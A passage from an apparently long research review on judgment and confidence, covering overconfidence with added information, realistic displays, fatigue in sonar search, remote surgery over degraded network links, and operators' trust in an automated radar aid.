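*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes the best-known experiment, which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. He asked 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates to read a case study of a young man in four parts. After each part, they answered the same five-option multiple-choice questions about him and rated their confidence. They got 26% right after the first part and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

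Guessing would have given 20%, so the file may not have contained much that helped with these questions. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people fail to use good information, but better evidence that their confidence can rise a lot when the information hardly helps.

Collins, in *Additional information*, describes a similar experiment with horse-racing handicappers, who are experts at predicting races. Each handicapper first saw the 5 variables he considered most useful, then 10, 20 and finally 40. With 5 variables, the handicappers picked the winner in 17% of the ten-horse races and expected to be right in 19%, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With 40, they still picked 17% of the winners but expected to pick over 30%. The extra confidence is harder to justify because they had ranked the later variables lowest themselves.

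*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence increased more than accuracy. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). People who knew a lot about college football predicted the winners of games from statistics such as each team's average yards gained, without knowing which teams were playing. They started with six statistics per team and received six more at a time until they had 30, making a new prediction at each step.

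| Experiment | Information | Accuracy | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case study | First part / all four parts | 26% / 28% | 33% / 53% |
| Horse races | 5 / 40 variables | 17% / 17% | 19% / over 30% |
| Football games | 6 / 30 statistics | 63% / 67% | 68% / 79% |

The football fans gained a little accuracy, but their overconfidence grew from 5 points to 12.

### Why confidence rises faster

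One explanation is that people count pieces of evidence without allowing for overlap. A football team that gains many yards usually scores many points too, so someone who already knows the yards learns less from the points than someone who doesn't.

A rough calculation, which is not in the football study, shows how much overlap the fans would have had to ignore. For a choice between two teams, each percentage can be converted to a z-score, as in signal detection theory. If all the statistics were equally informative and independent, and people combined them perfectly, the z-score would grow with the square root of the number of statistics. The apparent increase in evidence is therefore:

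(z-score after / z-score before)²

The fans had five times as many statistics. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, as if they had (0.440 / 0.332)² = 1.8 times as much evidence. Their confidence rose from 68% to 79%, as if they had (0.806 / 0.468)² = 3.0 times as much. On this account, they allowed for only part of the overlap among the statistics.

The same figures also fit the explanation Tsai and colleagues prefer, that people have trouble combining so many facts and don't take this into account. The later statistics may then have contained plenty of new information that the fans failed to use. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the same statistics to a formula. Overlap would be the more likely cause if the formula's predictions also stopped improving, but if they kept improving, the problem would be the fans' ability to use the information.

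Markman adds a third possibility, that someone with 30 statistics about a team can more easily pick out those that fit their first guess, because the statistics rarely all support the same prediction. Research by Hu and Simmons (2023) makes this more plausible. In ten studies, participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences, and some also gave a belief distribution, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Giving the distribution usually increased overconfidence, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed, although the researchers had expected it to reduce overconfidence. So people can become more confident without new information, just by thinking more about what they already have.

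New facts can also distract people from better ones. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports a betting experiment in which sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, but still believed that the names improved their predictions. A fan who recognises a famous team may pay less attention to how well it is playing this season. Overlap alone would not explain the fans' losses, because redundant information should leave accuracy unchanged.

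### Displays that look easy to understand

The experiments described so far gave people more facts. A sharper or more realistic picture may affect confidence differently, because people find it easy to look at and assume they have understood it.

Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, propose this explanation after a series of studies for the US Navy. In some, people identified ships and aircraft from either realistic three-dimensional icons or abstract military symbols. They preferred the icons and expected them to help, but did better with the symbols. Realistic icons of aircraft look much alike because real aircraft do, whereas the symbols were designed to be easy to tell apart.

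Another study tested ways to help people who monitor a busy display catch up after an interruption. Many participants expected an instant replay of what they had missed to be useful, but it was worse than no help at all because they missed new changes while using it. A table of the important changes improved response times by as much as 80% and reduced misses to zero, and it helped more than users had expected.

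These results support the idea that people mistake ease of viewing for understanding, since the participants overrated the realistic tool and underrated the unrealistic one. But Smallman and St. John are summarising their own research and give no sample sizes. They also report mainly what people preferred and expected, and someone who expects a display to help may still notice afterwards that the task went badly.

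Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012), in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, tested preferences and performance with weather maps. Students answered questions more slowly and made more errors when the maps showed variables irrelevant to the task, yet they favoured complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. Experienced meteorologists liked geographical realism as often as the students did and were more likely to want extra weather variables, although complex maps made them slower and less accurate too.

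The meteorologists may also have had a good reason for their choice. Hegarty notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More* that a complex map may slow a judgement about one variable but give a forecaster a deeper understanding of tomorrow's weather. An experiment that tests only that judgement does not measure the deeper understanding, so the other information on the map will appear to be clutter.

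Whether realism helps depends on the task. In *The effects of visual realism, spatial abilities, and competition on performance*, 104 men watched a dot move along a route and recalled the route more accurately from abstract road maps than from satellite maps. But in Stevens and Carlson's (2019) *Is simpler always better?*, 60 people memorised either a satellite map or a simple schematic one, then judged the directions of places from various imagined viewpoints. Those who had studied the satellite map were more confident and more accurate. Sharper drone pictures probably resemble the second case more closely, because the added detail helps an operator see whether a shape is a person.

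### A night of searching the sea floor

Confidence and accuracy can also diverge when the information stays the same but the operator's state changes. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues studied this in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), with military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. They analysed data from 36 people who stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched simulated sonar scans in four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., around midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. In three sessions, software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly. Each participant did one of the first two sessions without this help.

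Participants marked the objects they thought were targets and rated their confidence in each one from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how well these ratings separated hits from false alarms by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen hit had a higher rating than a randomly chosen false alarm, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and a score of 1 means that every hit was rated higher than every false alarm.

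The software's cues had no detectable benefit while participants were alert. Participants found 79.4% of the main targets with the cues and 78.7% without them, and their confidence scores were 0.75 with the cues and 0.74 without. As the night went on, they kept finding about 79% of the targets, and their false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 73%. (The rate is so high partly because the researchers did not count every rock that participants ignored as a correct rejection.) But the confidence score fell to 0.70 by the last session. Average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46, while confidence in hits stayed about the same.

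Trust in the software also fell, from 3.40 to 2.91 on the positive statements of an adapted Jian scale, although the software worked as before. Even so, participants' use of the cues hardly changed. In the last session they still accepted about 81% of the correct cues and 23% of the wrong ones.

Smith and colleagues attribute the decline in self-assessment and trust mainly to fatigue. The evidence for this is limited because everyone did the tired sessions last, after hours of practice and many wrong cues. The researchers note that participants did not report becoming more familiar with the software, but people can lose trust in a system after repeated errors without feeling that they know it better. The confidence scores also fit the fatigue explanation poorly. Participants who used the cues at 6 p.m., when they were most alert, had a score of only 0.71, compared with 0.78 for those who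 used them at 7 a.m. The low score at the end of the night was therefore practically no lower than a score from alert people.

The study can't show whether the cues helped tired operators keep finding targets, because nobody searched without cues during the night. Smith and colleagues think training and practice are more likely reasons, since participants in their earlier research kept up their performance without cues.

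The confidence score also leaves out the targets that participants missed, about a fifth of them, because people can't rate their confidence in an object they haven't noticed. An operator whose confidence perfectly separated her hits from her false alarms could still badly misjudge how many targets she had missed.

### Effort as a sign of success

People may also take their hard work as a sign that they did well. None of these experiments tests this idea properly. Oskamp's readers and the football fans spent more time on the task as they received more information, so both effort and the other things that changed may have contributed to their confidence.

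The sea-floor study offers slight evidence against the effort explanation. Alert participants took an average of 103 minutes with the cues and 89 without them, yet their confidence in their hits was almost the same (3.65 and 3.62). This evidence is weak because the difference in time was uncertain. A better test would give two groups the same pictures but make one group do more work to obtain them. If that group felt more successful without being more accurate, effort would be a good explanation.

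### Doubts about the overconfidence findings

A rise in confidence is reasonable when accuracy also rises, as it did for the drone operators who could request sharper pictures. People also commonly gather too little information. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, people who collected more information before making an estimate tended to perform better. This is only a correlation, since careful people may both collect more information and think harder, but it contrasts with the horse-racing result.

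Some overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Many people would say that New York is further north than Rome, because its winters are colder. They would be wrong, although judging latitude by climate usually works. A quiz full of such questions will make sensible people look overconfident. Researchers can reduce this problem by drawing questions at random from the cases people normally face. A drone experiment, for example, could use randomly chosen pictures from real searches.

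Scoring can create a similar illusion. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, describes a proposal that overconfidence is a statistical artefact caused by random error in people's judgements. Suppose an operator is right about 90% of clear pictures and 70% of blurred ones, and sees equal numbers of each. She knows these figures, but the confidence she reports is randomly 10 points too high or too low. Her average confidence is 80%, the same as her accuracy. Yet she is right only 90% of the time when she reports 100% confidence, and 70% of the time when she reports 60%. A researcher who looked only at her most confident answers would wrongly conclude that she was overconfident.

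Harvey objects that people who make this argument seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists originally set out to explain. The artefact also can't easily account for the football result. That study compared average confidence with average accuracy, so random errors in both directions would largely cancel out. The choice of games might explain why the fans were overconfident at the start, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the gap between confidence and accuracy grew, since the games stayed the same.

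Most of these experiments concern predictions or general knowledge, which is a more serious problem for research on drone operators. Harvey reports that researchers disagree about perceptual judgements, such as deciding what a picture shows. Some find only underconfidence, while others find overconfidence as well. A sharper picture therefore may not make operators overconfident, even though extra statistics have that effect on football fans.

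### When people can judge their own results

Self-assessment should be most accurate when people get prompt feedback on many similar decisions. In an example from Smallman and St. John, people judge distances accurately within arm's reach, where their own movements constantly correct them. Further away, they underestimate distances more and more but rarely find out. The same errors affect how they read three-dimensional displays. Weather forecasters, unlike Oskamp's psychologists, learn within a day or so whether it rained, and their stated chances of rain tend to match how often it does.

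However, feedback has to cover misses as well as false alarms. Rescue teams report back only on the cases a drone operator has called casualties, so she may learn to judge her precision well but still have little idea of her recall. Wiczorek and colleagues also found, using coloured cues, that feedback on answers does not necessarily teach people how much to rely on each source of information.

Training could fill some of these gaps. An instructor could mix pictures with known answers into a practice search, then show the operator every casualty she dismissed and every one her drones never reached. Before revealing these, the instructor could ask how many she thinks she missed, to see whether her estimates improve with practice.

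## Remote surgery over degraded video links

In the experiments on extra information, people's confidence often rose more than their accuracy. Studies of remote surgery test the reverse, where a poor connection degrades the operator's information. The operator's confidence can then fall sharply even while they still complete most of the task.

In the studies below, the operator steers the robot directly and depends on raw data, mainly live video of the instruments. The robot makes no decisions and gives no advice.

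### Steering a guidewire over a poor connection

In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a task from mechanical thrombectomy, a stroke treatment in which a doctor threads a thin guidewire through the arteries towards a blocked vessel in the brain so that the clot can be removed. The benefit shrinks with every hour of delay, and many hospitals have no specialist who can perform the procedure. A robot could let a specialist in another city operate.

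Eight clinicians and eight engineering students steered a real guidewire through a transparent 3D-printed model, which they viewed through a camera above it. The clinicians had 1 to 18 years' experience of procedures inside blood vessels, and the students had none. Participants had 150 seconds to steer the wire from the aortic arch, the large artery that curves away from the heart, to one of two arteries in the neck. Each person made two attempts in each of 15 network conditions, for a total of 480.

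Both the video and the operator's commands passed through software that imitates a network. The researchers could set four properties of the connection:

- Delay is the time that data takes to cross the link.
- Jitter is the variation in that delay.
- Packet loss is the share of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, that never arrive.
- Bandwidth is the most data the link can carry per second.

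Four of the conditions combined all four properties to resemble real connections. The mean times count each failed attempt as 150 seconds. The two middle means were calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Connection | Bandwidth (Mbps) | One-way delay (ms) | Jitter (ms) | Packet loss | Success | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regional (reference) | 60 | 15 | 1 | 0.01% | 30/32 (93.8%) | 63.5 s |
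| London to US west coast | 45 | 60 | 5 | 0.1% | 32/32 (100%) | 62.2 s |
| Europe to East Asia, degraded | 40 | 125 | 10 | 0.5% | 30/32 (93.8%) | 57.3 s |
| Geostationary satellite | 30 | 250 | 20 | 1% | 25/32 (78.1%) | 94.3 s |

Performance was similar over the three better connections but worse over the satellite link. Participants averaged 1.91 errors per attempt over the satellite link, against 0.56 to 0.75 over the others, where an error meant pushing the tip of the wire 10 mm into a wrong vessel. Attempts also took longer over the satellite link. Participants spent two thirds of the extra time on the first stretch, in the aortic arch, where the operator has to keep correcting the wire's direction.

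Four connections make six pairs to compare, so Chen and colleagues guarded against false positives with the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five, and so on. The satellite link was 30.8 seconds slower than the reference, but this difference was no longer significant after correction (p rose from 0.039 to 0.155). The satellite link was significantly slower than the American link (p = 0.026) and the East Asian one (p = 0.016). Participants probably happened to do a little worse than usual in the reference condition, because a link that is slower than two middling connections should also be slower than the best one.

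The drop in success is less certain. Fisher's exact test, applied here to the published counts for the satellite and reference links, gives a p-value of about 0.15. The evidence may be weaker than that suggests, because the test treats two attempts by the same person as independent.

### Workload rose before performance fell

Chen and colleagues reported participants' ratings on each of the six NASA-TLX subscales for these four connections. All six were highest over the satellite link, where effort was 25.1 points higher than over the East Asian link and frustration was 21.7 points higher. A higher score on the performance subscale means a worse self-rating, so participants' judgments of their own performance agreed with the recorded results at least in the clearest case.

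Mental demand and frustration had already risen step by step over the three better connections, although times and success rates had not got worse. Participants may have been working harder to keep up their results, or they may have seen that the connection was getting worse and rated the task accordingly, but we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

Either way, workload was higher when the video was worse, whereas in the drone search the group that could get better pictures reported more workload. The surgical operators never had to request a picture or decide whether it was worth the wait.

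### Confidence followed the picture

In the other conditions, the researchers changed one property at a time, which makes it easier to see what participants reacted to. They had to drop a sixteenth condition, with a bandwidth of 25 Mbps, because the video froze so badly that nobody could finish the task. These are four of the rest:

| Change from the reference | Median picture rating (1–5) | Median confidence (1–7) | Errors per attempt | Change in mean time |
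| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay of 300 ms | about 4 | 6 | 0.84 | +9.5 s |
| Packet loss of 5% | 1 | 3 | 1.19 | +14.2 s |
| Bandwidth of 40 Mbps | 4 | 6 | 0.44 | −6.6 s |
| Bandwidth of 30 Mbps | 1 | 3 | 0.94 | +8.1 s |

Participants did about equally badly with a delay of 300 ms and with a bandwidth of 30 Mbps, but their confidence was 6 with the delay and 3 with the limited bandwidth. Low bandwidth makes the picture break up, whereas a delayed picture still looks good.

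A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why a little packet loss ruins a video. The stream used about 30 million bits per second for 30 frames, so an average frame took 1 million bits, or 125,000 bytes. With 1,200 bytes in a packet, that makes about 104 packets. If the software doesn't resend lost packets, the chance that a whole frame arrives is:

(1 − loss rate)^104

This is 99% at the reference loss rate of 0.01%, 35% at a loss rate of 1%, and 0.5% at 5%. Compressed video mostly stores changes from one frame to the next, so an error can stay on the screen until the next complete frame, which could be two seconds away at these settings.

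Low bandwidth causes harm in much the same way. The video needed about 30 Mbps, so a 30 Mbps link had no spare capacity and lost 4.47% of the video packets. The satellite link had the same bandwidth and lost 5.37%, although the researchers had set its loss rate to only 1%.

Chen and colleagues also calculated the correlations between measures across the conditions for each participant. Perceived video quality had a mean correlation with confidence of 0.72 among clinicians and 0.74 among students, but its mean correlation with faster completion was only 0.18 among clinicians and 0.11 among students. Clinicians' perception of the delay was somewhat more closely related to their speed (0.37) than perceived video quality was, but less closely related to their confidence (0.52).

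The contrast is partly an artefact, because participants rated picture quality and confidence on the same form at the same moment, which tends to make the two ratings agree. Completion times are also noisy because there were only two attempts per condition. For example, participants were 6.6 seconds faster at 40 Mbps than at 60 Mbps, the reference condition, but nearly all of this difference came from two attempts that failed at 60 Mbps and succeeded at 40.

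Noise weakens a correlation in a predictable way. If a measure's repeatability is the share of its variation that would recur in a second test, then roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(repeatability of A × repeatability of B)

Noise probably doesn't fully explain why picture quality correlated less with clinicians' speed (0.18) than with their confidence (0.72). If the two relationships were equally strong, noise could produce that gap only if the times were about a sixteenth as repeatable as the confidence ratings, since (0.18 / 0.72)² is 0.06. That would be a lot of noise, even for two attempts.

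An earlier Japanese experiment better isolated the effect of picture quality. Akasaka, Hakamada and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance*, had 13 surgical residents use a robot to sew a model intestine in a hospital 150 km away. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbps to 3 Mbps raised packet loss from 0.04% to 4.82% but left the delay at 92 ms. The residents noticed a worse picture but no change in delay or in how the robot handled. All of them finished the task, but their average time rose from 350 to 386 seconds (p = 0.013). Two experts scored their skill and found no significant difference. The visibly worse picture therefore went with a modest loss of performance.

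The residents' fatigue also rose more over the poor connection (by 1.37 points against 0.68). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they happened to start those sessions less tired and finished both kinds of session at nearly the same level (3.54 and 3.60).

### Whether the clinicians were right to reject the connection

At 5% packet loss, participants in the guidewire study reached the target in 28 of 32 attempts, two fewer than in the reference condition. Yet all eight clinicians disagreed that the connection was acceptable for the task, which was too strict a judgment based on the success rate.

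Other results favour the clinicians. Errors rose from about 18 to 38 per 32 attempts, and the wire strayed outside the aortic arch 19 times instead of 4. An operator who takes a wrong turn in a plastic model loses only a few seconds pulling the wire back, but the same mistake could injure a patient's artery. The model also left out the harder parts of the operation, including clot removal, and operators worked from a clear camera view instead of the X-ray images used in a real procedure. With only 32 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 95%.

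Operators may also notice that video has degraded before it becomes dangerous. In *Impact of Image Latency and Frame Rate* (2025), seven operators treated simulated strokes and aneurysms while the researchers delayed the video or lowered its frame rate. Operators using a robot found delays of up to 250 ms acceptable. An observer counted 55 dangerous uncontrolled movements, 49 of them at delays of 450 ms or more. The operators' limit was therefore below the delays at which most of the dangerous movements happened, as a safety limit should be. Counting only the targets reached would have missed these movements.

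The clinicians' judgment is harder to justify at 1% packet loss. Half of them still rejected the connection, although participants succeeded in 31 of 32 attempts and took 1.3 seconds longer than in the reference condition. Concern for patients cannot fully explain the loss of confidence, because the students had never treated anyone and their confidence was just as closely tied to picture quality.

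Whether a poor connection is acceptable also depends on the alternative. Chen and colleagues cite figures showing that 4.4% of stroke patients in the UK receive a thrombectomy, though about 15% are eligible. A clinician might reasonably refuse a bad link when an ambulance could get the patient to a specialist in half an hour, but accept it when the patient would otherwise go untreated. The questionnaire covered acceptability for the task but gave no alternative for comparison.

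Evidence from patients does not yet show how degraded video affects remote surgery, because it comes from operations with good connections. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, randomly assigned 72 people who needed prostate or kidney operations to a remote surgeon or a local one. Remote surgery was no less successful, within a margin the researchers set in advance, and the medical teams' workload was similar. But the hospitals used dedicated lines with round-trip delays of 20 to 48 ms, and the video lost an average of at most 1.5 frames per operation.

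### Poor commands with a clear picture

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) examined the effects of degrading the operator's commands but not the video. Fifteen graduate engineering students used a surgeon's console to control two simulated robot arms, moving six small objects between posts and passing each from one gripper to the other in mid-air. Across 180 trials, the researchers dropped 10, 30 or 50% of the command packets, delayed packets by an average of 100, 300 or 500 ms, or cut the connection for up to three seconds at a time.

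| Condition | Average time per object | Objects moved successfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 22.1 s | 99–100% |
| 30% of command packets lost | 26.6 s | 97.8% |
| 50% of command packets lost | 36.2 s | 95.5% |
| 500 ms delay | 47.9 s | 92.2% |
| Worst interruptions | 64.3 s | 97.7% |

Losing command packets hinders operators far less than losing video packets. When 30% of commands were lost, the slowdown was not statistically significant at the study's strict threshold (p < 0.001). The console sent about 1,000 commands a second, each for a tiny movement, so operators could make up for lost commands by moving their hands a little further. Long interruptions slowed operators most but caused fewer failures than the longest delay, perhaps because operators can allow for an arm that has stopped more easily than for one that moves half a second late.

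The students rated their workload after each type of problem. Their ratings of their own performance fell as errors rose (r = −0.40) and as their movements became longer (r = −0.38). Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators were "acutely aware" of working less precisely. That is too strong, because a correlation of −0.40 means that errors account for 16% of the variation in the ratings. The conclusion also depends on a high score meaning good performance, whereas on the standard NASA-TLX a high score means poor performance.

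Still, the students had some idea of how they were doing, perhaps because a dropped object is easy to see on a clear screen. With broken video, an operator may miss her mistakes or suspect ones she hasn't made. The two experiments can't confirm this, because Chen and colleagues asked about confidence and compared each person's ratings across conditions, while the Virginia correlation combines different people. That correlation may partly reflect clumsy students knowing they were clumsy. Each rating also covered mild, medium and severe versions of a problem together.

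Operators' ratings can differ from their results even when the picture is clear. In *Impact of network performance on remote robotic-assisted endovascular interventions in porcine model*, Legeza, Britz and colleagues (2021) delayed commands by up to a second while three experienced operators, who didn't know the delay, steered guidewires through the arteries of a live pig. All 65 attempts succeeded and the times did not differ significantly, but the operators reported significantly more impact on the procedure from 400 ms upwards. The average rating rose only slightly, from 1 to 1.55 at 400 ms and 1.67 at a full second, on a scale from 1 (no impact) to 5 (unacceptable). Threading a wire may suit a delayed connection because the operator can push a little, stop and look.

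### Why average picture quality is a poor guide

If operators judge a connection mostly by how the picture looks, it matters whether its appearance predicts their results. In *VISTA*, Deng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark that degrades only the video. Fifteen trained operators wearing virtual-reality headsets used a robot arm to place four objects on pegs within 300 seconds. They completed 375 trials over five simulated networks.

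The researchers measured picture quality by software instead of asking the operators. One of their measures, PSNR, compares each received frame with the original:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / typical error in a pixel's brightness)

Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a higher PSNR means a more faithful picture. The pixel errors below are converted from the published averages.

| Network | One-way delay | PSNR | Pixel error | Freezes per minute | Success |
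| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital network | 3 ms | 42.0 dB | 0.8% | 0.0 | 97% |
| Urban 5G | 35 ms | 29.9 dB | 3% | 1.1 | 79% |
| Rural 4G | 150 ms | 21.9 dB | 8% | 4.5 | 35% |
| Low-orbit satellite | 30 ms | 21.4 dB | 9% | 3.4 | 71% |
| Geostationary satellite | 600 ms | 19.8 dB | 10% | 5.1 | 12% |

The last three networks delivered pictures of similar average quality, yet success ranged from 12% to 71%, and operators failed in different ways. Over rural 4G, the picture was poor most of the time and operators lost sight of the instrument's tip. Over the low-orbit satellite, the video was often usable but broke up in bursts. In the worst bursts, more than 85% of frames failed to arrive properly, but the picture recovered within seconds. Operators dropped or lost an object in 15% of trials, which a burst during a delicate movement would explain.

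69% of trials over the geostationary satellite link ran out of time. Operators saw the robot arm's movements more than half a second late, so they kept correcting a position that the arm had already left.

PSNR doesn't measure most of this degradation. An undamaged frame gets a perfect score even if it arrives late, and the researchers left frozen frames out of the average because there was nothing new to compare. A steady blur and a few seconds of severe distortion can also have the same average score.

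Ranking the networks by average quality still put the two best at the top and the worst at the bottom, with only rural 4G and the low-orbit satellite out of order. Average quality seems good enough to separate a good connection from a bad one, but it can't rank the bad ones. Five networks that differ in several properties at once are also too few to show how much each property contributes.

Human ratings of video quality may also fail to reflect delay. In the guidewire study, participants rated the picture at about 4 out of 5 however long the delay was, and their confidence stayed high. This did little harm at 300 ms with a slow-moving wire, but in a task like the one in VISTA, an operator reassured by a sharp but late picture could be badly wrong.

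The size of these effects doesn't carry over from one task to another. Operators placing objects over rural 4G, with 2% packet loss, succeeded 35% of the time, while those steering a guidewire with 5% loss succeeded 87.5% of the time. The 4G link also had a longer delay and lost packets in bursts, and the tasks had little in common. A hospital can't apply a packet-loss limit from either experiment to a different robot.

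### Confidence is not trust

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used a trust scale. Confidence and acceptability ratings are poor substitutes for one, because an operator can doubt her own skill, or refuse a bad connection, and still trust the robot.

When the tip of the guidewire moves late, operators may not know whether the cause is the network, the robot's motors or friction along the wire. Two participants in the guidewire study said they listened to the motors, which were in the same room, to work out where the delay came from. A surgeon in another city would not hear the motors and might blame the robot for a network fault.

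Participants could complete the short form of the Jian trust scale twice after each condition, once about the video link and once about the robot. Researchers could then see whether poor video lowers trust in a robot that is working perfectly.

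## Radar images judged with an automated aid

The surgical robots gave no advice, so operators with a poor picture had little other information. Other systems send the operator both a raw picture and the software's judgement of it, so she can trust or distrust the sensor and the software separately.

If the radar image gets worse, an operator may trust the automated aid less, especially if she thinks of the image and the aid as one system. But she may also depend on the aid more, because she can no longer judge the image well herself. Both can happen at once, since trust is an attitude and dependence is behaviour. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, describes research by Lee and Moray on a simulated juice plant, where the best predictor of whether people used automatic control was the difference between their trust in it and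 their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. So if a radar operator's confidence in her own judgement falls further than her trust in the aid, she may follow its advice more often while trusting it less.

### Spain's target-detection task

Spain asked 115 undergraduates to look for enemy soldiers and vehicles in simulated synthetic aperture radar images. This kind of radar builds an image of the ground from the echoes it collects as an aircraft moves. Spain excluded nine people who gave the same answer for every image, leaving 80 who had an automated aid and 26 who did not.

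Each picture appeared for one second. The aid then displayed a message that a target could be present, with a confidence of 75, 50 or 25%. It gave no advice on a quarter of the pictures. The confidence figures matched the percentage of pictures in each group that contained a target. Participants decided whether they had seen a target, rated their trust in the aid's diagnosis from 1 to 5, and then learned whether their decision was right. They gained a point for each right decision and lost one for each wrong one.

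Each participant judged 96 good images and 96 poor ones, which had twice as much random noise. Even the good images were hard to judge.

People with an aid read one of two descriptions of it, but the aid performed identically in both groups. Half read that it was an expert system from a top military research firm, already in use in the Middle East. The other half read that it was a novice system from a small technical college, with "relatively ineffective" algorithms.

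Because the aid never reported that a target was absent, Spain measured compliance as the share of pictures in which participants reported a target. This measure is awkward at 25% confidence, when the aid's message implied there was probably no target.

### Slightly less trust, more compliance

These are the results for people with the "expert" aid:

| Aid's stated confidence | Trust, good pictures | Trust, poor pictures | Compliance, good pictures | Compliance, poor pictures |
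| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 3.40 | 3.24 | 73% | 82% |
| 50% | 2.79 | 2.74 | 51% | 64% |
| 25% | 2.73 | 2.61 | 37% | 41% |

With poor pictures, participants trusted the aid slightly less but reported more targets. Across both labels, trust averaged 2.78 with good pictures and 2.63 with poor ones, a statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Picture quality had no detectable effect on scores from a version of the Jian scale, which participants completed after each set of pictures.

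The label had a larger effect on trust. Ratings of individual diagnoses averaged 2.92 for the "expert" aid and 2.50 for the "novice" one. Before the task, the aids had scored 4.82 and 3.64 on the Jian scale's trust statements. Afterwards they scored 3.31 and 2.84, so the label's advantage shrank from 1.18 points to 0.47 as people gained experience. (The scores may not be fully comparable, because Spain says only of the earlier ones that they left out the distrust statements.)

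Professionals' trust ratings can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that experienced airport screeners' trust ratings were unrelated to how often they followed a diagnostic aid, whether or not it indicated a threat.

Compliance also changed over time, but only with good pictures. When the aid was 75% confident, participants reported a target in 74% and 75% of the good pictures in the first two blocks, but only 63% in the third. Spain suggests that people notice an aid's mistakes more easily when they can see the picture well. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants learned the right answer after every picture, good or poor. They may also have got better at recognising targets in the good pictures and so needed the aid less.

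### The "expert" label and poor pictures

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss used the same task in a smaller experiment with 41 students. They measured compliance and false alarms but did not report trust ratings. They do not say whether these students were also in the dissertation's sample, so the two sets of results may not be independent.

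With good pictures, the label had no significant effect on compliance. With poor ones, it did when the aid was 50 or 75% confident:

| Aid's stated confidence | Good pictures, both labels | Poor pictures, "expert" | Poor pictures, "novice" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 77% | 85% | 74% |
| 50% | 52% | 66% | 53% |
| 25% | 34% | 37% | 42% |

The percentages come from the average number of targets that participants reported in each set of 24 pictures. (The paper's overall averages show more compliance with good pictures, contrary to its own text. These averages don't fit the individual conditions, so the paper probably swapped them.)

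The gap between the top and bottom rows shows how strongly the aid's stated confidence influenced people. It was 43 percentage points with good pictures, while with poor ones it was 48 points for the "expert" aid and 32 for the "novice" one. Poor pictures may have made people depend more on an aid with a good reputation and less on one with a bad one. The dissertation's results partly support this, since the gap for the "expert" aid was 36 points with good pictures and 41 with poor ones.

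### False alarms without any advice

When the aid was 75% confident, Spain and Bliss's participants raised false alarms for 63% of the good pictures without a target and 81% of the poor ones. It would be easy to conclude that poor pictures made people follow the aid into more mistakes. But false alarms rose just as much when the aid gave no advice:

| Aid's stated confidence | False alarms, good pictures | False alarms, poor pictures | Increase |
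| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 63% | 81% | 18 points |
| 50% | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| 25% | 26% | 41% | 15 points |
| No advice | 36% | 57% | 21 points |

Poor images made participants more inclined to report a target, whatever the aid advised. Random specks may have looked like vehicles, or participants may have preferred a false alarm to a miss when they were unsure. The dissertation's averages imply a similar increase among participants who never had an aid.

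Greater dependence on the aid also does not easily explain the row for 25% confidence. If people had followed the aid more closely, they should have reported fewer targets when it indicated that a target was unlikely, but false alarms rose from 26% to 41%. The effect of the label is better evidence of dependence, because people with the "expert" and "novice" aids saw equally poor pictures and differed only in what they had read about the aid.

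### How closely an operator should follow the advice

An operator with a poor picture has good reason to depend more on accurate advice. If both kinds of error are equally costly, signal detection theory gives the response bias that produces the most right answers:

best c = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / d′

Here p is the probability of a target according to the advice, and d′ measures how well the operator can tell targets from other things by looking at the picture. The smaller d′ is, the more the advice should shift her answers.

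In the invented drone search, Cleo had a d′ of 2.56 with sharp pictures, and Ann had 1.81 with blurred ones. If accurate software tells each of them that a picture has a 75% chance of showing a casualty, Cleo's best bias is −0.43 and Ann's is −0.61. With these biases, Cleo would raise false alarms for 20% of the pictures without a casualty and Ann for 38%. Ann's extra false alarms would come from making the best use of a blurred picture, so they would not show that she trusts the software too much.

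If the picture is worthless, the operator should simply follow the aid's advice. The poor radar pictures were nearly worthless. Spain's participants averaged a d′ between −0.10 and 0.06 with them, depending on the aid's confidence, compared with 0.45 to 0.79 with good pictures.

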